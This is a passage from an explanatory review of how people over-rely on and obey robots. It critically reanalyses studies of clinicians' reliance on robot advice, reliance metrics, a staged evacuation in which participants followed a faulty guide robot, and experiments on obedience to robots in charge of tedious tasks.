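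Overreliance is most likely just after good advice turns bad, because people who have learned to accept the advice keep accepting it. Gombolay and colleagues claim that the robot's physical presence reduced this problem. In their 2016 study, after the switch from good to bad advice, clinicians accepted 4 of 25 bad recommendations from the robot (16.0%) and 4 of 15 from the computer (26.7%). If the two did not differ in their effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 44% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Each session had eight or nine recommendations, so the 25 decisions came from about three people and the 15 from about two. One unusually trusting nurse could therefore account for the whole difference.

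The larger 2018 sample allows a fuller comparison. The quality of the advice was the same in sessions 1 and 2 and changed in session 3.

| Error | Adviser | Session 2, no change | Session 3, after the change | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Robot | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 4.7 |
| False acceptance | Computer | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) | 11.0 |
| False rejection | Robot | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) | 8.6 |
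| False rejection | Computer | 7 of 57 (12.3%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) | 5.7 |

Gombolay and colleagues report that false acceptance rose significantly for the computer (p = 0.036) but not for the robot (p = 0.461). The computer's p-value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07, above their own threshold of 0.05. They also give the robot's rate after the change as 16.0%, apparently a leftover from 2016, but the counts in the table give 14.3%.

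Even if one rise were correctly found to be significant and the other not, that wouldn't show that the robot and the computer differ, because two rises of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The rises have to be compared directly. The computer's is 6.3 points larger than the robot's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −11 to +24 points, so the result is inconclusive. Comparing only the rates after the change, 14.3% against 17.6%, is also inconclusive (p = 0.65).

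By contrast, when bad advice turned good, false rejections rose more with the robot than with the computer, though this difference could also be due to chance. By the last session, clinicians whose advice had turned bad accepted 5 of 52 bad recommendations from the robot and 3 of 55 from the computer, so any advantage of the robot had disappeared.

The rises also compare different people, so they don't show anyone changing their behaviour. Those who received bad advice in session 2 had received it from the start, while those who received it in session 3, about six for each adviser, had begun with good advice. Depending on the order of their sessions, some of the session 3 group could also have switched advisers when their advice changed from good to bad.

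Gombolay and colleagues support their claim with another test, which compared the false acceptance rates for the robot and the computer before and after the change. The computer's rate after the change was the highest of the four (p = 0.002). A result like this can arise largely because people make more mistakes after a change, whoever advises them. The study is reasonable evidence that clinicians refuse most bad advice from a robot, but it doesn't show that a robot's body helps them notice when the advice gets worse.

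In the pilot on the real ward, three staff members used the robot over three hours. They asked it ten questions. Seven led to a successful exchange, and three failed because of background noise. A resource nurse suggested using the robot to teach new nurses. That may be a good use, but new nurses would also be the least able to recognise its mistakes. The trial was not designed to measure how often anyone followed a wrong answer.

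### Recording the person's own answer first

A nurse who accepts a bad recommendation may have been about to make the same choice herself. The robot then did no harm, but her choice still counts as a false acceptance in the two-by-two table. To separate agreement from influence, experimenters can ask for the person's own answer, show her the advice and then ask for a final answer, though the labour-ward experiment did not do this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used such a sequence.

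In the earlier example, the fitter is right 75% of the time and the pump robot 90%. Suppose she first writes down her own choice for each of 200 jobs. The robot alone is right on 45 jobs, and she alone is right on 15. They agree on the other 140 and are both wrong on 5 of those. She keeps her answer whenever the robot agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches to the robot's answer on 36 of the 45 jobs where she was wrong and on 6 of the 15 where she was right.

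*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and other recent studies would summarise this with three fractions, all restricted to the 60 disagreements, because agreement doesn't reveal whether the advice had any effect:

- The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the robot's answer: 42/60 = 0.70.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and good advice in which she changes to the right answer: 36/45 = 0.80.
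- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and bad advice in which she keeps her answer: 9/15 = 0.60.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits the last two measures to Schemmer and colleagues. Ideally, both equal 1. The simple table would record 11 false acceptances out of 20 bad assignments, a rate of 55%. But on 5 of those 11 jobs, the fitter had already chosen the wrong option, so the robot misled her only 6 times.

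The switch fraction alone doesn't show whether people switch when they should. Suppose a colleague with the same skill also switches in 42 of the 60 disagreements, but does so on 30 of the 45 jobs where he was wrong at first and 12 of the 15 where he was right. His relative self-reliance is only 0.20, and he gets 168 jobs right to her 180.

The difference between them grows if the robot gets worse. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes advice. In the terms used here, with p as the person's accuracy and r as the robot's, it is:

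final accuracy = p·r + p·(1 − r)·(relative self-reliance) + (1 − p)·r·(relative AI reliance)

The three parts cover the jobs where both are right, where only the person is right and where only the robot is right. If r falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the two workers keep their habits, the fitter's final accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, the same as she would achieve alone. Her ability to pick out bad advice keeps her from falling below that level, even though she hasn't noticed the change. Her colleague's accuracy drops from 84% to 61%, well below what he would achieve alone.

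A safeguard may also affect only one of these fractions. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a study in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. Judged by final accuracy, such explanations could look successful even though people were no better at resisting bad advice.

Researchers don't agree on how to label the cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three approaches, and the table shows part of that comparison.

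| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
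| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

A worker who corrects her mistake by taking good advice counts as relying appropriately under one approach and as over-relying, to her benefit, under another. A percentage for "overreliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rows it includes. As used here, overreliance includes the third row, where the person's own judgement was better. It includes the first row only if another source, such as the note on the press, would have corrected her.

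Some advice is a number rather than a choice. For this, experimenters use the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the fitter expects a job to take 40 minutes, the robot forecasts 60, and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that, of the usual measures, only this one extends to answers that aren't discrete. It is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It also doesn't depend on who was right, so a weight of 0.75 may reflect good or bad judgment.

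All these measures share a drawback when the robot gives instructions. The pump robot sends the fitter to bench 4 before she has thought about where the bearings should go. If an experimenter asks her to choose a bench first, she may remember bench 2 and become harder to mislead than on an ordinary day. The experiment would then underestimate overreliance. But without her first answer, the experimenter can't tell whether the robot changed her mind.

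Researchers can sometimes detect the robot's influence instead by checking whether a person made the same mistake as the robot. In the experiment in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a robot recommended wrong answers on five test items, and the researchers counted how often participants chose those same wrong answers. If an item has seven equally tempting wrong answers, two independent mistakes match only one time in seven. With two options, only one answer is wrong, so mistakes always match and the method could not show whether the robot influenced a choice between bench 2 and bench 4.

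Researchers can also measure how carefully people consider advice. Clinicians in the labour-ward study took an average of 2.35 seconds to respond to bad advice and 2.05 seconds to respond to good advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). These times are hard to interpret because participants could decide while the voice was still speaking. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people check what they are told, since heavy reliance with little checking may signal a problem even when the usual measures look fine. In the workshop, that would mean noting whether the fitter reads the warning on the press, because a fitter who never looks may still have a perfect record for months if the robot happens to make no mistakes.

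### Trust questionnaires and early choices

Questionnaires are easier to run than tests with planted mistakes, but they measure attitudes, so a hospital couldn't use them to find out how many bad recommendations its nurses accept. In the labour-ward study, clinicians' average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.17 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice, so they noticed the difference. Trust in the robot (4.22) and in the computer (4.16) was almost the same. Participants rated the robot more favourably on 7 of 37 questions, but these were about things like whether it could be a friend or felt like a social being.

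On three other questions, about deception, suspicion and security, the quality of the advice affected ratings of the computer more than ratings of the robot. Gombolay and colleagues take this as a sign that people tolerate a robot's errors better, which they welcome because every robot will make some. It could equally be a warning, because opinions that barely change when the advice gets much worse show what Lee and See call poor resolution. The evidence for either reading is weak, since the three p-values are between 0.046 and 0.047 and about two questions in 37 would fall below 0.05 by chance.

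In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) tested whether a questionnaire or a person's early choices better predict later compliance. They reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear added a short delay, while meeting a threat without it meant a virtual death and a long delay. Before starting, participants filled in the Disposition to Trust Inventory, twelve statements about how far one can generally trust other people.

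The questionnaire failed to predict whether people would follow the robot's first recommendation in any of the three experiments. It also failed to predict later compliance in two of them. In the third, people who scored one point higher complied about 5 percentage points less, the opposite of what its designers would expect. Early choices did better:

| Participants | Early behaviour | Difference in later compliance (points) | p |
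|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online | Followed the first recommendation | +8.6 | 0.001 |
| 198 online | Complied throughout the first mission, rather than never | +24 | below 0.001 |
| 49 military cadets | Followed the first recommendation | +4.3 | 0.017 |
| 49 military cadets | Complied throughout the first mission, rather than never | −1.5 | 0.82 |
| 148 online | Followed the first recommendation | +11.5 | below 0.001 |
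| 148 online | Followed the recommendation after the first mistake | +18.7 | below 0.001 |
| 148 online | Complied with every recommendation up to that point, rather than none | +31 | below 0.001 |

The failure among the cadets is surprising, because fifteen choices should reveal more about a person than one. Gurney and colleagues can't tell whether the small sample, the design or the measure caused it. The cadets worked with a different robot in each mission, so their compliance in the first may have depended on that particular robot. In the third experiment, adding the choice after the first mistake raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained from 4% to 22%, a large improvement that still left most of the differences between people unexplained.

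The comparison puts questionnaires at somewhat of a disadvantage. The questionnaire used here came from research on online shopping, doesn't mention robots, and had never been tested against what shoppers did. Questions about the specific robot, asked after people had some experience with it, might predict more. Early choices also have an advantage because they are the same kind of behaviour as the later choices, in the same task.

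Another difficulty is that Gurney and colleagues predicted compliance in general, not overreliance. Even the worst robot in the first experiment was right 80% of the time, so people who complied a lot were mostly doing the right thing. Predicting overreliance would require counting separately how often people followed the later wrong recommendations. In the third experiment, the robot made its first mistake at building six, and people who followed its advice at building seven went on to comply more than the others. They may have been right to follow it at building seven, since the robot had made only one mistake.

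## Why people keep following a robot that has made mistakes

Following a robot after one mistake in six buildings may be sensible, but following one through a smoky hallway just after it lost its way to a meeting room looks much less so. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested the second situation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. They expected people not to follow the robot after seeing it fail, but all 26 participants in the main experiment followed it.

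### The evacuation experiment

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment whose participants thought they had come to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 participants straight to the room, but took the other 13 into the wrong room first and drove round in a circle twice.

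Once a participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was there, lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different way out, the doorway the participant had come in through.

The researchers then tested other failures with 16 more people. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, lists three conditions: a broken robot (by subtraction, five people), an immobilised robot (five) and incorrect guidance (six). Several participants saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had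 no discernible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

That majority may include people who stayed beside the robot. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have done so too. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen some failure followed or stood by the robot, while Robinette's totals imply 26.

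A result of 26 out of 26 doesn't mean that everyone would follow such a robot. If the true share of followers is p, the chance that 26 people in a row all follow is p^26. The exact 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/26) ≈ 0.87

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 87% to 100%. For the 13 who had watched the robot go astray, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75. This rules out a very large effect of the failure. If the detour had cut the share who followed to 50%, all 13 would follow in only about one in 8,000 such experiments. If it had cut the share to 85%, all 13 would follow in about one in eight, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. The follow-up conditions are too small to support much of a conclusion separately. Even if all five people in one of them had followed, the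 lower bound would be only 48%.

The 26 people who followed the robot also may not have made a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and the way back led through smoke. Even without a robot, someone might have looked for another way out. The dark room is a better test, because nobody had a good reason to think it led outside, but only six people faced it.

### Urgency, knowledge, politeness or disbelief

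Wagner and colleagues are especially interested in how the emergency itself affected people. Earlier research suggests that people in emergencies become passive and accept directions readily. Stress may also narrow their attention to the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. Many participants concentrated almost entirely on the robot and didn't notice the exit sign. If they never saw an alternative, they had nothing to compare with the robot's directions, and Wagner and colleagues accept that trust may not have affected their decision.

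Participants may instead have thought that the robot had information they lacked. Alan Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". A visitor could reasonably suppose that a robot built for emergencies is connected to the building's smoke detectors, and a detour on the way to a meeting wouldn't disprove that. When the researchers asked participants afterward whether they trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they did, but they may have inferred their trust from what they had just done.

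Participants may have followed the robot out of politeness, even if they were not afraid and had no belief about what information it had. The researchers had asked them at the start to follow it, and a cooperative person might assume that the request still held. This would also explain why two people stood waiting with the robot, although confusion would explain it equally well.

Finally, participants may not have believed the fire was real. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Scores on a scale of realism were low, according to Wagner's slides. Someone who thinks the fire is staged has nothing to lose by following the robot. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one based on stress, because a person who isn't afraid has no reason to become passive or overlook an exit sign, but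 the two could apply to different people.

The main experiment can't separate these explanations because all 26 participants followed the robot, so no difference between them can predict who follows. For the same reason, it is only weak evidence against disbelief that, as Wagner and colleagues note, people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic. An experiment in which some people refused would have been more informative.

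### The same group's online simulations

The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot because participants in their earlier simulations had done so. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to navigate a virtual maze, with the option of using a robot as a guide. Those who had two rounds could try the robot in one maze and then decide whether to use it in another.

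In one version of a maze experiment, participants were paid about $2, plus up to $1 more for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, they reported less trust in it, but the share who chose to use it fell by only 30%. Comments suggested that people who no longer trusted the robot still thought it was better than no guidance. In another version, the researchers described the maze as an emergency, and the participant's character survived only if it got out within 30 seconds. People were already 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first round, and after a single failure the share who followed it fell by 50%, roughly in line with the trust they reported.

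The group also built a virtual office that resembled the setting of the later physical experiment. The robot met the participant at the entrance, took either a direct or a roundabout route to a meeting room, and reappeared when an emergency began. As before, far fewer participants followed the robot in the emergency if it had taken the roundabout route. The researchers then tested whether an apology or a promise could get people to follow it again.

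The physical experiment therefore contradicted a prediction that the researchers had good reason to make. Real smoke may have caused stress that a screen can't, but the two robots also presented the choice differently. The online robot asked people whether they wanted its guidance, which reminded them that they could say no, while the robot in the hallway just pointed. Assignments at work are usually more like the hallway. The pump robot, for example, names bench 4 without asking the fitter whether she wants to be guided there.

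Later work supports the finding that people readily follow a physical robot in a staged evacuation. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it. The study compared individuals with groups and one evacuation robot design with another, so the overall figure is better evidence that people will follow a robot than that they will keep following one after it makes a mistake.

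### Errors that seem to belong to another situation

People can notice a robot's error and still think it is irrelevant to the robot's current instructions. Most participants who had been on the detour recognised it as a mistake, but they may not have taken it as a sign of how the robot would behave in a fire. If so, their trust was specific to the task, in Lee and See's sense. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, which fits this account.

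Participants in the virtual office saw a similar detour before a similar emergency, and many of them held it against the robot. People are evidently able to connect a robot's detour with how well it will guide them in an emergency, so something about the physical setting must have stopped participants there from making that connection or acting on it.

A robot's past error is a reason to doubt its next instruction only if the two share a cause. If the pump robot clips a bench with its cart, the fitter learns little about whether its schedule is reliable. If it sends a colleague to a lathe that is out for maintenance, she has good reason to doubt its instructions to her, because the same out-of-date records may list a faulty press as working. But she may see the mistake as her colleague's problem, since the lathe is a different machine at the other end of the workshop. A worker who can't see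 where the robot's information comes from has to guess which of its past errors matter.

### Trust after weeks without an incident

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) studied how people rely on a robot that works well for a long time before it fails. They asked 110 participants to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a boring drive to a village where they could find out whether the feeding had worked. If it hadn't, they could call relatives for help. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat died if the participant went into the jungle on those days.

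Before the trip, participants watched a video in which the robot prepared food either successfully or badly. They also read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The averages for all participants were:

| Time | Trust, from 0 to 10 | Checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, with the failures | 3.4 | 2.6 |

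The video had a large effect on initial trust, which averaged 3.5 among people who had seen the robot fail and 6.5 among those who had seen it succeed. After an imaginary week the averages were 6.8 and 7.6, so seeing a single failure had lost most of its effect. Good reviews raised initial trust by less (5.3 against 4.7), and that effect soon faded too. After the later failures, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less (2.98 against 3.87), perhaps because they were more disappointed.

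The participants had less evidence than their trust suggests. They saw the result of a feeding only on days when they made the drive, which they did about eight times on average in the first three weeks. Eight successes out of eight rule out only a success rate below about 63%, by the formula used for the evacuees. On the other days they saw pictures of the jungle. They may have treated days without bad news as days on which the robot had worked, even though they had stopped looking. Similarly, a worker who stops checking a robot's assignments can grow more confident in the robot without learning anything new about it.

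Overall, 58.2% of the cats died: 52% among people who had seen the failed demonstration and 64% among those who had seen the successful one. This difference could be due to chance. With roughly 55 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 6 points fewer deaths to 30 points more after a successful demonstration. The video also had no significant effect on how often people checked. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that a person's own experience outweighs demonstrations and reputation. The trust ratings support this well, but the deaths are weaker evidence because the experiment could have missed a useful protective effect of seeing the failed demonstration.

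Skipping a check also isn't quite the same as obeying a wrong instruction. The participants resemble a fitter who concludes that a press is sound because there was no warning. They also had reason to take the risk, since they found the safari much more attractive than the drive and no real cat was in danger. They rated the feeding robot only moderately realistic, although they said they had behaved much as they would in real life.

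### Odd requests that look harmless

Some people keep obeying a robot even though its errors have lowered their opinion of it, as participants did in a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues. More than half of them followed requests such as pouring orange juice over a plant. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes the setting as a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire had adapted for research.

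This is weak evidence that they trusted the robot's judgement. A guest in a research house may pour orange juice on a plant without believing that this is good for it. They may assume that the plant belongs to the researchers, that the researchers know what their robot is asking for, and that a little juice won't matter. When the pump robot assigns a job, by contrast, one bench is better than the other, and a worker who complies may believe that the robot has picked the better one.

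Booth and colleagues ruled out one of these explanations by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Their robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Wagner and colleagues report that groups did so about 70% of the time, and that individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food-delivery robot. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had opened the door anyway. Some of them may have thought of the bomb only in hindsight, although the students had recently received security warnings. People may not stop to consider what could follow from an act as ordinary as holding a door open or starting a press.

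If a robot's mistakes have only minor consequences, people may also see no reason to think worse of it. Sarkar and colleagues had participants assemble a toy race car under time pressure with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Depending on the condition, Baxter failed to pick up a component, gave wrong instructions for the first steps, did both or made no mistake. Unlike in Salem and colleagues' experiment, the faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy or competent participants thought the robot was. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the type of task may matter. A missing toy car part is also easy to forgive, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that the faults had no effect.

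### Blaming the person when robot and memory disagree

A robot's error can't reduce people's trust in it if they attribute the error to someone else. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot that manages a family's healthcare. The robot says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that the right time is 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication.

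Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. Wang and colleagues then asked what had most likely caused the disagreement. The answers were closely related to the choice:

| Most likely cause | Participants | Share who chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for example through a faulty memory | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| The robot, for example through a malfunction | 35 | 46% |
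| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

More people blamed the user than the robot, and nearly all of those who blamed the user went along with the robot. But participants chose a time before they explained the disagreement, so some may have picked the robot's time first and then decided the user's memory was faulty to justify that choice. The 81% of evacuees who said that following the robot meant they trusted it may also have arrived at that explanation only after following it.

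Half of the participants saw a version in which the robot explained its records, including an edit from an iPad through the family's shared account. Of these, 22% blamed the user, compared with 50% of those who got no explanation, and 35% thought someone else had changed the information, compared with 5%. The explanation had much less effect on what participants would do. Of the 83 people who got the explanation, 52 (63%) chose the robot's time, compared with 61 (73%) of the 83 who didn't. This difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no effect and with a reduction of about 25 percentage points.

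Wang and colleagues describe the general preference for the robot's time as a tendency towards overtrust. But the study doesn't establish which time was right, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The memory of 5 pm also belonged to a fictional user, and a patient who clearly recalls a doctor's instruction might be harder to persuade. Of the 35 people who blamed the robot, 16 would still have taken the medication at the time it gave, which is a stronger sign of a problem.

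The fitter could easily reason like the majority. If the robot sends her to the press and she vaguely remembers hearing that its gauge was off, she may decide that she is thinking of another press or that someone has since fixed the gauge. Each time she resolves a disagreement this way, she doesn't count it as a mistake by the robot.

### When people stop following

Some of these experiments also show what makes people more willing to refuse. People are more likely to question a robot when it makes an obvious mistake in the task at hand, such as pointing evacuees to a dark, blocked room. A specific reason to doubt the robot's information also seems to help, since only about a third of the people who thought someone had edited the medication schedule would have followed it. In the mazes, people were more selective when told that their character's survival was at stake than when offered a dollar.

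Seeing other people do something different may affect whether people follow a robot more than its earlier mistakes do. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a virtual experiment in which a robot took participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes on the way. In the emergency that followed, it directed them to an exit on the right, and some of them saw a crowd running to the left. In one version a robot led them all the way to the exit, while in the other, robots posted along the route only pointed the way.

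| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

With the robot that led people, the earlier mistake alone reduced the share who followed by a fifth, and the crowd alone reduced it by two fifths. If the two effects had multiplied, 36% of people who saw both would still have followed (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6), but fewer than 12% did. One interpretation is that people remember a robot's mistake but don't act on it until they have somewhere else to go. In the workshop, a fitter who saw the robot make a bad assignment last week might still go to bench 4 when it sends her there this week if she is alone, but change her mind if she sees two colleagues taking their bearings to bench 2.

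The crowd isn't necessarily right, and people who run after it may be relying too much on each other. The percentages also come from people at computers, who in this group's earlier work gave up on a faulty robot far more readily than people in a hallway with real smoke. Wagner reports mixed results from attempts to confirm the simulations physically, and the group has turned to virtual reality to make staged emergencies more convincing. Nobody in the hallway experiment saw a crowd run the other way, so the 13 people who followed the robot after its detour might have left it as soon as someone else did.

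## Robots in charge: obedience, rank and acceptance of their power

In Wagner's virtual evacuation, people were most likely to leave the robot when they saw a crowd run the other way. A worker may not feel as free to do so. She may see two colleagues carry their bearings to bench 2 and still go to bench 4, because the robot assigns the jobs and she thinks she should do as it says. She would then be obeying the robot because of its rank, whether or not she believed it was right. Researchers have tested how far such obedience goes by putting robots in charge of dull office work, games and cooking. Most of them recorded whether people followed instructions, but few had the robot give a wrong one, so few of these experiments can show overreliance.

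### Why a person with less power goes along

*Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) reviews several definitions of power. An early one equates power with influence, so a robot has power over a worker if it changes what she does, but not if she refuses its instructions. Many psychologists now define power as control over something another person values, such as money. By that definition, a robot that allocates overtime has power over the worker even when she ignores it. Hou and colleagues treat authority more narrowly, as legitimate power, which people obey because they accept that the robot's position gives it the right to direct them.

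The psychologists French and Raven listed five sources of power. The table applies them to the fitter and the faulty press.

| Source of power | Why the fitter might run the press |
|---|---|
| Reward | The robot gives better jobs to people who accept its assignments |
| Coercion | The robot reports refusals to her supervisor |
| Legitimacy | Management put the robot in charge of assignments, and she accepts that |
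| Expertise | She thinks the robot knows more about the press than she does |
| Reference | She likes the robot and feels that they belong to the same team |

Only expertise requires her to think the robot is probably right. In the other four cases, she may believe the note on the press but run the press anyway, complying with the robot without relying on its judgement.

An experiment therefore shows overreliance only if the robot's instruction is wrong, the person has better judgement or a better source available, and they let the robot's output replace it. Asking people why they complied doesn't settle the last point, because trust is an easy explanation to give afterwards and a more flattering one than giving in. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that researchers frequently use compliance as a measure of trust, and that participants typically agree, when asked, that they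 complied because they trusted the system.

### Renaming files for a robot

In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter urge volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and many continued despite their distress. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), researchers at the University of Manitoba explain that they wanted to know whether a robot placed in a managerial position would have any actual authority. They wanted a harmless task that people would still rather not do, so they chose renaming computer files by hand, from "jpg" to "png".

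*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared obedience to a human experimenter with obedience to a Nao, the small humanoid robot that later advised clinicians in the labour-ward study. Participants were given sets of files that grew from 10 to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and nobody told them how many sets there would be. When they showed reluctance, the experimenter urged them on with phrases modelled on Milgram's. Anyone still working when the session ended at 80 minutes counted as obedient. Obedience was 86% with the human and 46% with the robot.

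These percentages would fit 12 of 14 people obeying the human and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. With groups that small, the true share who obey the robot could be between about 19% and 75%, and a gap between human and robot at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can keep some people doing a task they want to stop, but weaker evidence of how much less authority a robot has than a person.

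Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) added other robots in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, where 38% of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed one that resembled a computer server. They found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and concluded that about half of people will continue a tedious task when a robot tells them to after they have said they want to stop. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. The figures for the Nao and the human match those of 2013, so the 2016 paper apparently includes the earlier data and doesn't independently replicate that comparison.

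These experiments show people giving in to pressure from a robot, which is different from overreliance. Someone who renames her six-hundredth file knows what the file should be called and that she would rather stop, but she obeys anyway. The same pressure could also lead people to follow a wrong instruction if a robot gave one.

It is also unclear whom the participants were obeying. Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, point out that in such experiments a human researcher introduces the robot as the experimenter or coach, so its authority comes from outside the robot. A participant may think the university wants the files and the robot is passing on the message. But the human experimenter had the same university behind him and still obtained more obedience, so the university's backing can't explain the gap between them. In a workshop, the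 robot has the backing of an employer who can penalise refusal.

### Slower work under a robot

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) compared a humanoid robot with a human supervisor in a similarly tedious task. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. This 12-point gap would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only with about 112 or more people in each group. A larger share of participants obeyed the robot here than in the Manitoba experiment, but the difference could be due to chance, or to differences in the robots or participants.

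The larger difference was in how people worked. Under the robot they averaged 82 seconds per file and 224 files, while under the human they averaged 23 seconds and 355 files. The two averages for the robot are inconsistent, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few very slow participants probably raised the average time. Still, the file counts alone suggest that a person can obey a robot by staying at the desk, yet do much less than she would for a human. Similarly, a fitter who doubts an assignment could go to bench 4 as told but work slowly there.

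Human coaches also kept people working longer than robots did in an experiment by Haring and colleagues (2019), in which participants searched blurred radar images for hostile targets. After participants first wanted to stop, a human coach kept them going for an average of 27.6 minutes, compared with 9.7 minutes for a more human-looking robot and 11.4 for a less human-looking one.

When Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's experiment, 90% of participants went to the end of the shock scale whether a human or a robot gave the orders. With obedience this high, a difference between the two would be hard to detect. Participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real, a common objection to experiments of this kind. Studies of tedious work are more relevant to ordinary jobs, and in those studies people generally obeyed humans more than robots.

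### Robots in power and robots as peers

Besides urging someone to continue, a robot in charge might change what people think is the right answer, but the findings on this conflict. *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023) found that robots in power can influence people's decisions more than humans do. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which each participant worked with a human and a robot and was influenced more by whichever had authority.

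Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found that the humanoid robot Pepper was generally more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. According to University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, they introduced Pepper to some participants as the experimenter, and these participants dealt with nobody else. For others, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper helped. Everyone did three tasks twice, first with Pepper offering money for correct answers and then with it imposing financial penalties for incorrect ones. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* explains that the researchers measured Pepper's influence by comparing people's answers before and after its suggestion.

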